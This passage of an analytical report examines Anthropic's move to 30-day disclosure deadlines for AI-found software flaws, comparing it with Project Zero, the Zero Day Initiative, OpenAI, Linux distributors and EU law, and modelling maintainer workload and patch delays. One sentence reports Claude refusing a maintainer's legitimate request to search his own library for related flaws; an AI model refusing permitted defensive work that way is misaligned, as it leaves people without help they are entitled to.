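He then opened his proposed fix for public review by other developers. Review normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. Within about ten minutes of the fix becoming public, his website was receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes, and released the corrected version on 22 August.

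The timing suggests that the fix prompted the probes, but doesn't prove it. Automated scanners constantly test websites for this well-known type of flaw, and Madhavapeddy's account doesn't include how many similar requests he received on an ordinary day. He also didn't report that any of the probes led to a break-in. If he is right about the cause, somebody can react to a simple fix in minutes, but the case doesn't show how often this happens or whether it would work for a flaw that is harder to exploit.

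Madhavapeddy concluded more broadly that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an attacker to find it. His experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because he already knew from the private report which code to examine and what sort of mistake to look for. An outsider with only a rumour would have had more to search.

He also cited two cases with firmer evidence of attacks. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. For Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* includes a report of widespread attacks on a pair of WordPress flaws barely three days after disclosure. These cases show how fast attackers can move, but they don't establish the usual speed, because people write about them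 for being fast.

The cohttp case also shows a problem with starting Anthropic's wait once a patch is "available", because an open-source fix can be public before there is a release to install. Until the release, attackers can study the fix while most users can do nothing. A maintainer can avoid this by reviewing the fix privately and publishing it with the release, though fewer people would then check it.

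### Does withholding the details still help?

Anthropic gave no separate reason for shortening the wait after a patch. Its argument about rediscovery applies to the time before a patch. Once a patch is out, the flaw is effectively public, and the case for waiting depends on whether attackers need Anthropic's explanation to use it.

If attackers can work out how to exploit a flaw from its patch, withholding the details does little for users and hinders defenders. An administrator who knows how the photo viewer's flaw works can check whether anyone has already used it, block dangerous pictures, and decide whether the update can wait until the weekend. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait after a patch. But if most attackers can't build an exploit from the patch, the wait protects people who install the update late.

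Many organisations install fixes late. According to xm4ch1ne, the security-testing firm Edgescan found that its customers took an average of 54.81 days to fix serious flaws in web applications in 2025. The average has stayed between about 48 and 76 days since 2019. These figures are only a rough guide to the patch gap, because some of the flaws were in the customers' own code. CISA now tells US government agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

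A simple model shows what the 15 days are worth. If users install a patch at a steady rate and take *m* days on average, the share still unpatched after *t* days is

S = exp(−t / m)

The photo viewer's patch comes out on 14 January, so Anthropic would publish the details on 13 February under the new policy and 28 February under the old one. The share of users still at risk on each date depends on how quickly they update:

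| Average time to install | Unpatched on 13 February (day 30) | Unpatched on 28 February (day 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | 1% |
| 55 days | 58% | 44% |
| 180 days | 85% | 78% |

If users take about 55 days on average to update, as in Edgescan's data, 14% of them would have updated before the details came out under the old policy but will still be unpatched when they come out under the new one. Another 44% will be unpatched on both dates, but attackers will be able to read the details 15 days sooner. Across all users, the average time spent running the flawed version after its details are public rises from 24 days to 32.

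If users update at a steady rate, the first group can't exceed about 15% of them, whatever that rate is. It could be larger if many organisations install updates on the same day, for example during monthly maintenance that falls between 13 and 28 February. In the model, neither 30 days nor the old policy's 45 protects many users if they take 180 days on average to update.

These users are worse off only if an attacker needed the details. Mandiant's study of 2023 found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Of the flaws with at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks. Attackers quickly used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was public, but took much longer to use a complicated flaw in Fortinet's security devices, despite public exploits and immediate publicity.

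An older study found that it matters whether an exploit comes out before or after the patch. Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v6* followed flaws for about 15 months and compared how fast organisations fixed them with how fast attacks spread. Attackers were ahead for about nine of those months, and for 12 if an exploit came out before the patch. Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v7* found that defenders appeared to do better against attackers when the exploit came out after the patch. That supports withholding details until there is a patch, but it doesn't show whether to wait another 30 or 45 days. Attacks took about two and a half months to reach half of their eventual spread, which is longer than either wait.

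Withholding details probably helps most with flaws that are hard to work out from the patch but easy to use once explained. AI is shrinking that group, because attackers can use a model to work out the flaw. The shorter wait before publishing details is therefore reasonable for software that most people update within a few weeks, although the attack data up to June don't yet show that the old, longer wait had stopped working.

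On the day of the patch, Anthropic could help defenders by publishing the affected versions, a temporary workaround and the signs of an attack. It could withhold only the steps for reproducing the flaw, so that attackers don't get a finished exploit. A longer wait for those steps would suit libraries such as cohttp, because their fixes reach users only after other developers rebuild their own programs. Anthropic hasn't said whether its exception for patches that are hard to deploy would cover such libraries.

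## Can maintainers fix serious flaws in 30 days?

A maintainer can often fix one serious flaw in 30 days. Fixing several at once is much harder, especially for volunteers, and a fix for an industrial or medical system can take months to reach the affected machines. Anthropic's patch rates make maintainers look slower than this, partly because Anthropic counts a new report the same way as one sent in March.

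### Why 12% isn't a 30-day fix rate

By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported (6%), according to figures Coopersmith posted the next day. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 of 5,087 patched (12%).

VulnCheck's June count of ageing findings implies that, as of May, Anthropic had sent more than 80% of its reports within the previous six weeks. Some reports will never lead to a patch, because they are wrong or the maintainer won't fix the flaw. The patch count also misses some fixes that maintainers didn't announce.

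A fairer test is to follow only the reports sent by 22 May, which were all at least 164 days old on 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings could raise that figure to 55%, if they made up 28% of these reports, as they did of the whole ledger in November. The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must have been for later reports. It therefore appears that many of these flaws went unfixed for more than 30 days, and even for more than 90. But about 70% of the reports (1,129) were unchecked findings, and Claude had rated only 175 of those critical or high.

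Maintainers patched a larger share of the serious flaws. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 critical or high-severity flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75 (14%). That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 flaws (2%). Maintainers presumably fix dangerous flaws first. Outside firms had also checked most of the serious findings, so those reports were probably easier to act on.

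The gap between reports and patches is a bigger concern than either percentage. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, or six or seven reports for every patch. Maintainers released about three patches a day over the summer and nearly four a day in the autumn. At four a day, they would need about three years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, or a year and a half if half of them need no patch. A shorter deadline may persuade maintainers to work on Anthropic's reports first, but it doesn't increase the hours they can work.

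### How long does a fix take?

Anthropic said in May that critical and high-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That is less than 30 days, but the average can include only flaws that already have a patch. If ten flaws are reported on the same day and maintainers fix three of them after 7, 14 and 21 days, the average is 14 days, even if the other seven are still open a year later. Anthropic's average could have covered at most 75 of the 530 open-source flaws.

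The ledger gives dates for individual flaws, but few of the dates are easy to interpret. The clearest case is a memory error in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-HN9XZXJ9 · freerdp* (2026). The maintainer received the report on 30 April, replied the same day and released a patch 13 days later, on 13 May.

Other entries record fixes that look too quick. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the maintainers of the encryption library wolfSSL received a report, acknowledged it and released a patch, all on 7 May. For the c-blosc2 flaw described earlier, Anthropic dates the patch to the day of the report but the maintainer's acknowledgement to 43 days later. A developer can fix a small mistake in an afternoon, but some of these fixes may have begun before the report, or the dates may be wrong. Anthropic has a procedure for correcting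 patch dates it published in error.

OpenSSL's April advisory could mislead in a similar way. The project had 91 days to fix one flaw, because AISLE reported it before Anthropic did. The fix came 28 days after Anthropic's report, so counting only from that report would make it seem to meet the new deadline.

A larger set of fix times comes from Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, who studied flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. He compared the large firms that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with other vendors. Before the firms got access, both groups were slow:

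| Vendors | Typical time from report to fix | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that later got Mythos Preview | 109 days | 28% |
| Other vendors outside China | 97 days | 35% |

The typical times are geometric means, converted from Mosk's averages of logarithms, so a few very long waits affect them less than they would affect an ordinary average. The data cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, so the share of all reported flaws fixed within 90 days was probably even lower.

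These vendors may have taken more than 30 days because they were working to a later deadline. The Zero Day Initiative allowed 120 days when Google compared deadlines in 2015. Project Zero allowed 90, and vendors met that deadline for more than 95% of the flaws it reported. The two teams report different flaws to different vendors, so the deadline can't explain the whole difference in fix times. Still, the comparison suggests that many vendors take roughly as long as they are allowed, and that past fix times overstate how long they need.

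Some well-funded organisations can fix many flaws at once. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes this speed to the businesses fixing their own code, and says open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure.

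The firms with Mythos Preview also kept up with outside reports while publishing far more flaws of their own. Mosk estimates that their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to Chinese technology firms. They fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative about 28% sooner relative to other vendors. That estimate is too uncertain to show a real improvement, but it does rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Epoch AI (2026) also found that 21 large organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before Mythos Preview's announcement.

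Even these firms may have a backlog. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms he studied. He acknowledges that a shortage of people to fix flaws may be holding up those not yet disclosed.

### What does a maintainer have to do?

Writing the patch is often the quickest part of a fix. For the caption flaw in the photo viewer, the whole job might look like this:

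| Step | Work for the photo viewer | How much AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Open the picture and watch for a crash | A lot, if the report includes a working test picture |
| Find the cause | Trace the crash to the missing length check | A lot |
| Write the patch | Reject long captions | A lot, for a simple mistake |
| Test for side effects | Make sure ordinary captions still appear on every supported system | Some, but a person has to decide how the viewer should behave |
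| Release | Build, sign and announce a new version | A little |
| Pass it on | Get the patch to everyone who ships the viewer in their own products | A little |

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a study of reward programmes for people who find flaws, similarly says that AI can speed up diagnosis and the drafting of patches, but that AI-written reports can delay the start of a fix by adding to the work of checking and sorting.

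Flaws that depend on timing are harder to handle at nearly every step. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux* (2026) describes one in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. When a user with two connections logs off on one, the server waits for requests to finish on that connection but not on the other, so it can delete a record that the other connection is still using. A maintainer may have to run the test many times to see the error. The proposed fix changes when the server deletes the record, so the maintainer also has to check that no other code relied on the old timing.

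Suppose a volunteer spends six hours a week maintaining the photo viewer, or about 26 hours in 30 days, and that each flaw takes two hours to confirm, two to diagnose and patch, and four to test and release. The volunteer can fix three flaws before the deadline. If AI reduced the time for diagnosis and patching to zero, the volunteer could fix four.

Anthropic has reported an average of 7.5 flaws per project. At eight hours each, that is 60 hours of work, or ten weeks for this volunteer. Releasing several patches together would save some time. But the work is unevenly spread, with three projects (wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice) accounting for 37 of the 95 CVE records on the dashboard.

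The last two steps can take weeks even when the patch is ready. Two of the three fixes that Malcolm checked in February were still waiting for a release. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their users, then have to ship the fix. Mosk found that distributions took a median of one day after publication to fix flaws in software from the firms with access to Mythos Preview. But before those firms had access, distributions had fixed only 79% of such flaws within 30 days of publication, and 61% of other flaws.

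Giving distributions advance notice can itself cause problems. Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel*, described a flaw that a researcher reported on 18 March to a private list for distributions and, at about the same time, to the kernel's security team. The researcher had followed outdated instructions, and Solar Designer wrote that the two groups "immediately had a coordination problem". Kernel developers need time to write a fix, so if distributions are told at the same time, they have nothing to package yet.

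### How are maintainers coping?

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity. Those who asked it to slow down said they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers were also receiving a large number of low-quality AI-written reports from other people, which they had to read before dismissing.

The lead developer of curl said security reports to the project had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). The article urged AI companies to show restraint and not use open-source projects as a testing ground for their models. It also warned that finding flaws does little good if a project isn't healthy enough to respond.

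Maintainers are acknowledging a smaller share of Anthropic's reports, which may be another sign of strain. The share was 91% on 22 May, according to the dashboard at that time, but only 71% on 2 November. Part of the fall is probably due to a change in who received the reports. As of May, every direct report had gone to a maintainer who had asked for it, and people who ask for reports are more likely to answer them.

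Maintainers seem to have said little publicly about the November announcement. The complaints above came earlier, when the deadline was still 90 days, and were about the number of reports. A maintainer who was struggling then is unlikely to welcome a 30-day deadline, but any estimate of how many object would be a guess.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, offer an economic explanation for the strain. "Bugonomics" is their name for the study of what it costs to find, prove and fix flaws. They divide the total cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

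C(total) = C(G) + C(V) + C(I) + C(R) + C(T)

C(G) is the cost of generating candidate flaws, C(V) of checking them, C(I) of working out how much harm they could do, and C(R) of preparing a patch and tests. C(T) is the cost of prioritizing the flaw, reviewing the patch and shipping it. AI has made C(G) very low. But C(T) falls mainly on maintainers, who in open source often do this work unpaid on evenings and weekends.

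Pesoli and colleagues' best example is an early search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as vulnerabilities, about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report takes between half an hour and two hours to check. At that rate, checking them all would take 56 to 224 hours, or about 2.5 to 10 hours per confirmed vulnerability, before anyone reviews a patch. These hours are illustrative rather than measured, and some of the other 90 reports may have described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

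Pesoli and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the search should also pay for checking the findings and preparing patches. They would judge a programme by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Outside firms check some reports for Anthropic, but maintainers may still have to do much of the checking for the 63% that Anthropic sent directly.

### Does Anthropic's help reduce the work?

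Anthropic mainly tries to ease the extra pressure on maintainers by including practical guidance with every report, and a patch or workaround where possible. This should help, since Mozilla told Anthropic that it valued short test cases, detailed demonstrations and suggested patches. But a suggested patch mostly saves the two hours our volunteer spends diagnosing the flaw and writing a fix. The volunteer still has to test the patch, and may take longer to understand somebody else's patch than to write a one-line check.

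The guidance also varies. The published wolfSSL report describes the flaw in a single sentence, with no technical details and no input to trigger it. It invites readers to email Anthropic if they need a demonstration. The c-blosc2 report is similar. The outside firms that contacted the maintainers may have sent more than Anthropic published, but a maintainer who received only this much would have to do most of the work of confirming the flaw.

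Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace before sending many reports is more useful. Suppose it has 12 serious flaws in the photo viewer and agrees to send three a month. The volunteer can then fix each group within 30 days. But Anthropic wouldn't report the last three until day 90, and they might not become public until day 120. Users would be exposed to those three flaws for longer than the old deadline would have allowed if Anthropic had reported all 12 at once. An agreed pace therefore moves some of the delay to the period before Anthropic reports a flaw, when no deadline applies. Anthropic also doesn't define how many reports count as "large volumes", so a project might receive five or six without any agreement.

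OSS Scanner adds work in the short term because it finds more flaws, which the maintainer then has to check. It suits a project with paid staff who would rather have the findings early. A volunteer who is already behind would do better not to apply.

Claude for Open Source offers eligible maintainers and contributors six free months of Claude Ultra, a paid subscription. They can use it to trace the cause of a flaw, draft a patch and write tests, all steps that AI speeds up. The 30-day deadline has no end date, so it would still apply after their free access ended.

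The Cyber Verification Program adjusts Claude's safeguards for people who do legitimate defensive work. It could help with the problem Madhavapeddy had in August, when Claude refused to look for related flaws in a library he helps maintain. Maintainers should probably apply before they receive a report, since applying afterward would use up part of the 30 days.

The 14-day extension gives our volunteer another 12 hours to work, enough to fix one more flaw. A volunteer who is on holiday when the report arrives might not qualify for it.

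Money to pay people would help most. In March, seven companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour, so the grants could buy 50,000 to 125,000 hours. At eight hours a flaw, Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take about 41,000 hours. The money looks sufficient for those reports alone, but it also has to cover reports from everyone else. A newly hired expert also wouldn't immediately know the photo viewer's code as well as the volunteer does.

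### Industrial and medical systems

The deadline is hardest to meet for machines that their owners can't easily switch off. Anthropic says it will agree on a schedule with the vendor when software is hard to deploy, but it may not be obvious which vendor that is.

The dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in open62541, a free library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Suppose the library's maintainer releases a patch for a flaw like this on day 20. A company that makes factory controllers then takes 60 days to add the new version to its own software and test it. A factory that uses the controller installs the update at its next planned shutdown, 180 days later. The maintainer has met the 30-day deadline, but the controller remains vulnerable until day 260.

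Anthropic would normally publish full technical details on day 50, when even the company that makes the controller hasn't finished testing. It can make an exception for a patch that is hard to deploy. But it is dealing with the library's maintainer, who may not know which controllers contain the code, because anyone can use an open-source library without telling its developers. The same is true of wolfSSL, which is in billions of devices.

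A hospital could face the same delay. If an X-ray workstation used the photo viewer's caption code, the workstation's manufacturer would have to wait for the viewer's maintainer to finish the patch, then make sure that it didn't change what doctors see. The hospital would then have to take the workstation out of use to install the patch.

In October, Anthropic announced a programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems, Kovacs reported. Those defenders could use Claude to find which machines contain a flawed library, but Claude can't bring forward a planned shutdown.

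A factory or hospital that can't install a patch may still be able to disconnect the machine from the network or block the kind of file that triggers the flaw. A workaround within 30 days is therefore more realistic for these systems than an installed patch. Anthropic could withhold the steps for reproducing the flaw until the manufacturers release their own updates.

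## How do other organisations set their disclosure deadlines?

Google's Project Zero announced a 30-day deadline on 13 November 2026, three days before Anthropic did, but Project Zero's deadline won't apply until January 2028. Most other finders allow more time than Anthropic, and OpenAI sets no deadline. But a few open-source projects want flaws in their own software published sooner than before.

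### Project Zero's new rule

Project Zero's policy is now called "Full X". The team publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, even if the vendor patches it sooner or never patches it. X is currently 90, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Flaws reported before X changes presumably keep their original deadline.

Project Zero no longer gives users 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the details. It has also dropped the 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. If a vendor's patch were due on day 92, Project Zero would therefore publish the flaw first, as Google did in January 2015 when it published the Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's fix.

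Project Zero now allows few exceptions to its deadline. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero can publish early if somebody else has made the details public, or if the vendor asks it to. It can also delay publication to prevent widespread harm, which it has done five times in 12 years. Its July 2025 list of extended deadlines has ten flaws because some delays covered several at once, such as four in Samsung's Exynos modems. The longest delay was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that Google kept private for 216 days.

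### Why did Project Zero change its policy?

Like Anthropic, Silvanovich argued that AI makes several parties more likely to find the same flaw. She also argued that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero treats the time between patch and exploit as zero, which she called a reasonable but imperfect model. On that assumption, withholding details after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. The assumption is too pessimistic for most flaws, which attackers never exploit, but it may be right for the prominent targets that Project Zero prefers.

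The other reason is workload, because Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old policy, it had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed. This often took several exchanges, and was especially hard when the code ran only on the vendor's own servers. Some vendors also switch off part of the program instead of patching the flaw. Project Zero will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on them, so both sides can automate the process.

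This last argument applies even more strongly to Anthropic, which has thousands of open reports and was already behind with its ledger. Its rules still depend on a flaw's severity, the date of its patch and the maintainer's progress, so somebody has to check all three to work out when to publish. A fixed date would be easier for Anthropic to keep and for outsiders to check.

### Why is the change gradual?

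Before deciding, Project Zero consulted the vendors it sends the most reports. They worried mainly that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that a very short deadline would push them to fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more severe ones from other finders. A vendor that couldn't meet the deadline might also stop trying.

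Project Zero accepted that waiting still has some benefit in the short term, and chose a schedule that it considers challenging but realistic. It gave vendors 416 days' notice of the 30-day deadline. Anthropic gave maintainers 46 days' notice, and it didn't mention consulting any of them in its announcement.

It seems backwards that volunteers on open-source projects will have a 30-day deadline for serious flaws a year before Apple does. Anthropic reports mainly to open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. The most recent reports on Google Project Zero's public list went to Apple, which has paid security teams.

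Anthropic can reply that longer deadlines also do harm. Silvanovich called the old timeline "clearly insufficient", yet Project Zero will keep the 90-day limit until February and then use a 60-day limit for the rest of 2027. If rediscovery is as common as both organisations believe, users will be at risk in the meantime. Anthropic also gives itself more room to make exceptions, so a short deadline does less damage when a maintainer can't meet it.

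But the vendors' concern about giving up is serious for Anthropic, because it has already let some of its own deadlines pass without publishing. Project Zero is in a much better position, since vendors have met nearly all of its deadlines.

### How do the two policies compare?

| | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 days for serious flaws from 1 January 2027 | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
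| Severity | 30 days for critical and high, 45 for the rest | One deadline |
| After a patch | Usually waits 30 days before giving full details | No wait |
| Extensions | 14 days on request, if Anthropic agrees | None, apart from rare exceptions |
| Main recipients | Open-source projects | Large vendors |

Project Zero sets a single deadline because severity doesn't change the chance that attackers will find a flaw. But the risk to users depends on both that chance and the harm that follows:

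expected harm = chance that an attacker finds the flaw × harm if the attacker uses it

Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of finding each of two flaws before the patch. One would let them take over 1,000 computers, and the other would let them crash 1,000 photo viewers. The expected harm is 50 computers taken over from the first flaw and 50 crashed photo viewers from the second, so it makes sense to hurry the maintainer more over the first.

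Project Zero can manage without severity tiers partly because it reports only flaws of substantial severity. Anthropic reports a wider range. Outside firms rated about a quarter of the findings in its November severity table medium or low, and under a single 30-day deadline those would compete with the serious ones for vendors' time. An advantage of a single deadline is that a vendor can't get more time by calling a flaw mild.

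Suppose Anthropic and Project Zero each report the caption flaw in the photo viewer on Monday 1 March 2027, with a high rating, and the vendor releases a patch 20 days later, on 21 March. Anthropic would generally publish the full details on 20 April, 30 days after the patch. Project Zero would publish them on 30 April, 60 days after the report. Without a patch, Anthropic would publish on 31 March and Project Zero still on 30 April.

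Changing the date of the patch shows how differently the two rules work:

| Patch released | Anthropic publishes full details | Project Zero publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 60 |
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 60 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Day 40, with Anthropic's extension | Day 70 | Day 60 |
| Never | Day 30 | Day 60 |

Under Anthropic's policy, users get 30 days to install a patch, whenever it arrives. Under Project Zero's, they get whatever is left of the 60 days, which is 55 if the vendor patches on day 5 and none if it patches on day 60. Project Zero's rule should therefore give vendors that care about their users more reason to patch quickly, but vendors didn't patch noticeably faster when Project Zero tried the same incentive in 2020.

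From January 2028, Project Zero will publish on day 30 in every row of the table. If a vendor releases a patch on day 20, users will have ten days to install it, compared with 30 under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic will be stricter with vendors than Project Zero in 2027, but by 2028 Project Zero will give vendors no more time than Anthropic to fix serious flaws, and will give users less time to install the patches.

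### Finders with longer deadlines

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days. If the vendor still has no patch and no reasonable explanation, the organisation publishes a limited advisory with advice on protecting the software. It can publish 15 business days after its first message if the vendor doesn't respond to two attempts at contact, and possibly to an intermediary. If the photo viewer's vendor ignored a report sent on 4 January 2027, the organisation could publish on about 25 January, nine days before Anthropic's deadline.

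The Zero Day Initiative sets shorter deadlines for flaws that the vendor has already tried and failed to fix. The vendor gets 30 days if the flaw is critical and attackers are using it or are about to, 60 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and the faulty patch offers some protection, and 90 days in other cases. These tiers are sensible because the vendor has already studied the flaw and attackers have had a patch to learn from.

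VulnCheck, which has criticised Anthropic for being late, also gives vendors 120 days. Both companies can help their own customers during the wait. The security company TrendAI, which owns the Zero Day Initiative, may give its customers filters to block attacks the same day it contacts the vendor. VulnCheck may give its customers details of the flaw before there is a patch. A long deadline is therefore less dangerous for those customers than for people who get no warning.

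CERT/CC still publishes after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch exists. It negotiates other dates when necessary, and before publication it may inform anyone it trusts who can help, including operators of critical infrastructure. If the vendor disagrees with its assessment, it also publishes the vendor's statement. When Anthropic refers a serious flaw to CERT/CC, the 30-day deadline will usually leave CERT/CC little time to do any of this.

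### OpenAI has no deadline

OpenAI declines to commit to a publication date for flaws it finds in other people's software, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if it can't reach the vendor, or if the vendor hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence".

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) explains OpenAI's approach to deadlines by saying that it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which might take more time and collaboration to fix. Anthropic also expects AI to find more flaws, but concludes that maintainers should have less time because other people will find the same flaws. Models were much weaker when OpenAI wrote its explanation, and its view may be shifting.

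In October 2026 it proposed a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The maintainers and their partners confirm the flaw and test a fix. They then give early warning to selected organisations, such as hosting companies that can block attacks. Next they inform governments, and then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch comes out, they publish guidance and help people install it. The maintainers decide who hears about the flaw early.

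This plan still has no fixed date. The participants would reconsider their schedule if attackers started using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if work on the fix stalled. OpenAI is asking maintainers and others how long disclosure windows should be.

The plan grew out of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI and its partners spent about two months preparing a response. Anthropic's usual 30-day deadline would have passed about halfway through that period, although Anthropic could have made an exception for such widely used software.

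The case supports arguments for both longer and shorter deadlines. Publishing after 30 days could have exposed a huge number of websites before their operators were ready. But two firms had found the flaw separately, so an attacker could have found it too, and each extra week of preparation gave attackers more time.

Telling more people in advance also makes a leak more likely. Project Zero's 2025 guidance was to refuse by default any request to share its reports with third parties. It had seen such sharing slow patches, lead to inconsistent decisions about whom to include, and increase the risk of leaks. OpenAI's plan is to limit the risk by giving each participant only the information it needs, but even a new firewall rule can reveal what kind of flaw it protects against.

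Google has its own AI system for finding flaws, Big Sleep. In July 2025, Willis included it in Project Zero's trial of announcing each report within a week. Silvanovich doesn't mention Big Sleep in the new policy, so the system may instead follow Google's company-wide rules. As of August 2026, those rules still gave vendors 90 days, with a 14-day grace period. Whichever policy applies, vendors probably have at least 90 days for now to fix a flaw that Big Sleep finds.

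### The Linux distributors' 14 days

Linux distributors use a private mailing list to prepare updates before a flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days of secrecy, with fewer than seven preferred. These limits are short because the software's own developers should normally have a fix ready before anyone writes to the list. For flaws in the Linux kernel, the finder must wait for the fix before writing to the list.

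The distributors mostly keep to this schedule. Openwall's records to October 2026 cover 139 reports, which stayed private for a median of 6.73 days. One group of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security feature, stayed private for 14.15 days in early 2026 while distributors waited for the patches to reach the official kernel code.

A maintainer has to fit this period inside Anthropic's deadline. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw in an open-source photo viewer on 4 January and the maintainer wants to give distributors a week's notice, the fix has to be ready by 27 January, which leaves 23 days to write and test it. The maintainer also has to keep the fix out of any public repository until then, because distributors generally consider a flaw public once anyone can read its fix.

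### Projects that want less secrecy

Some maintainers have shortened the deadlines for their own software. GNOME, which makes a popular Linux desktop, cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. GNOME (2026) explained that people other than the regular maintainers sometimes fix a flaw once it has a CVE record. They can't help while the report is confidential, so a long wait only delays the fix. GNOME expected the shorter limit to work better even without the rise in AI-generated reports.

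The best argument for giving volunteer projects a short deadline, which Anthropic didn't make, is that publishing a flaw might attract someone who can fix it. If nobody on the project has time to fix the caption flaw, another 60 days of secrecy won't help. But attackers may exploit the flaw before a new volunteer fixes it. The argument is much weaker for closed-source programs, because outsiders can't fix them.

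CPANSec, a security group for the public archive of Perl software, cut its default disclosure deadline from 28 days to 14 because many security people now consider flaws that AI can find to be effectively public (CPANSec, 2026). Some Perl developers objected. The group replied that the 14 days are a recommendation and that it will work with anyone who needs longer.

According to GNOME, the Linux kernel project now immediately publishes reports that appear to be AI-generated. GNOME considered this extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to drop everything else. Coopersmith (2026), however, listed the kernel and three DNS servers (programs that translate website names into network addresses) as projects whose maintainers seemed to doubt the value of keeping flaws found with AI secret. If the kernel's developers publish one of Anthropic's reports on the day they receive it,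 Anthropic's deadline no longer affects when that flaw becomes public.

| Organisation | Usual limit if there is no patch | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| CPANSec, for Perl software | 14 days | Yes, from 28 |
| GNOME, for its own software | 30 days | Yes, from 90 |
| Anthropic | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | Yes, from 90 |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No, as of June |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Yes, in November |
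| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | No, as of September |
| OpenAI | None | New plan for critical flaws, still without a deadline |

Anthropic's 30-day deadline is now among the strictest set by organisations that find flaws, but it is no shorter than the limit GNOME chose for itself. Every organisation that changed its deadline in 2026 shortened it, and all of them gave AI as at least part of the reason.

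### What does European law require?

These deadlines are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal ones for vendors. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

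The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users, but it doesn't have to publish the technical details.

The Act covers companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have a narrower reporting duty. A volunteer who gives away software without making money from it generally has no reporting duty. Neither does Anthropic when it finds a flaw in somebody else's product, although finders can report flaws to the authorities voluntarily.

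Suppose Anthropic reports the caption flaw to a commercial vendor on 4 January 2027. The vendor doesn't have to tell the authorities, because nobody is known to be using the flaw. On 20 January the vendor learns of an attack, so it must send a warning by 21 January and a fuller notification by 23 January. If it releases a patch on 27 January, its final report is due by 10 February.

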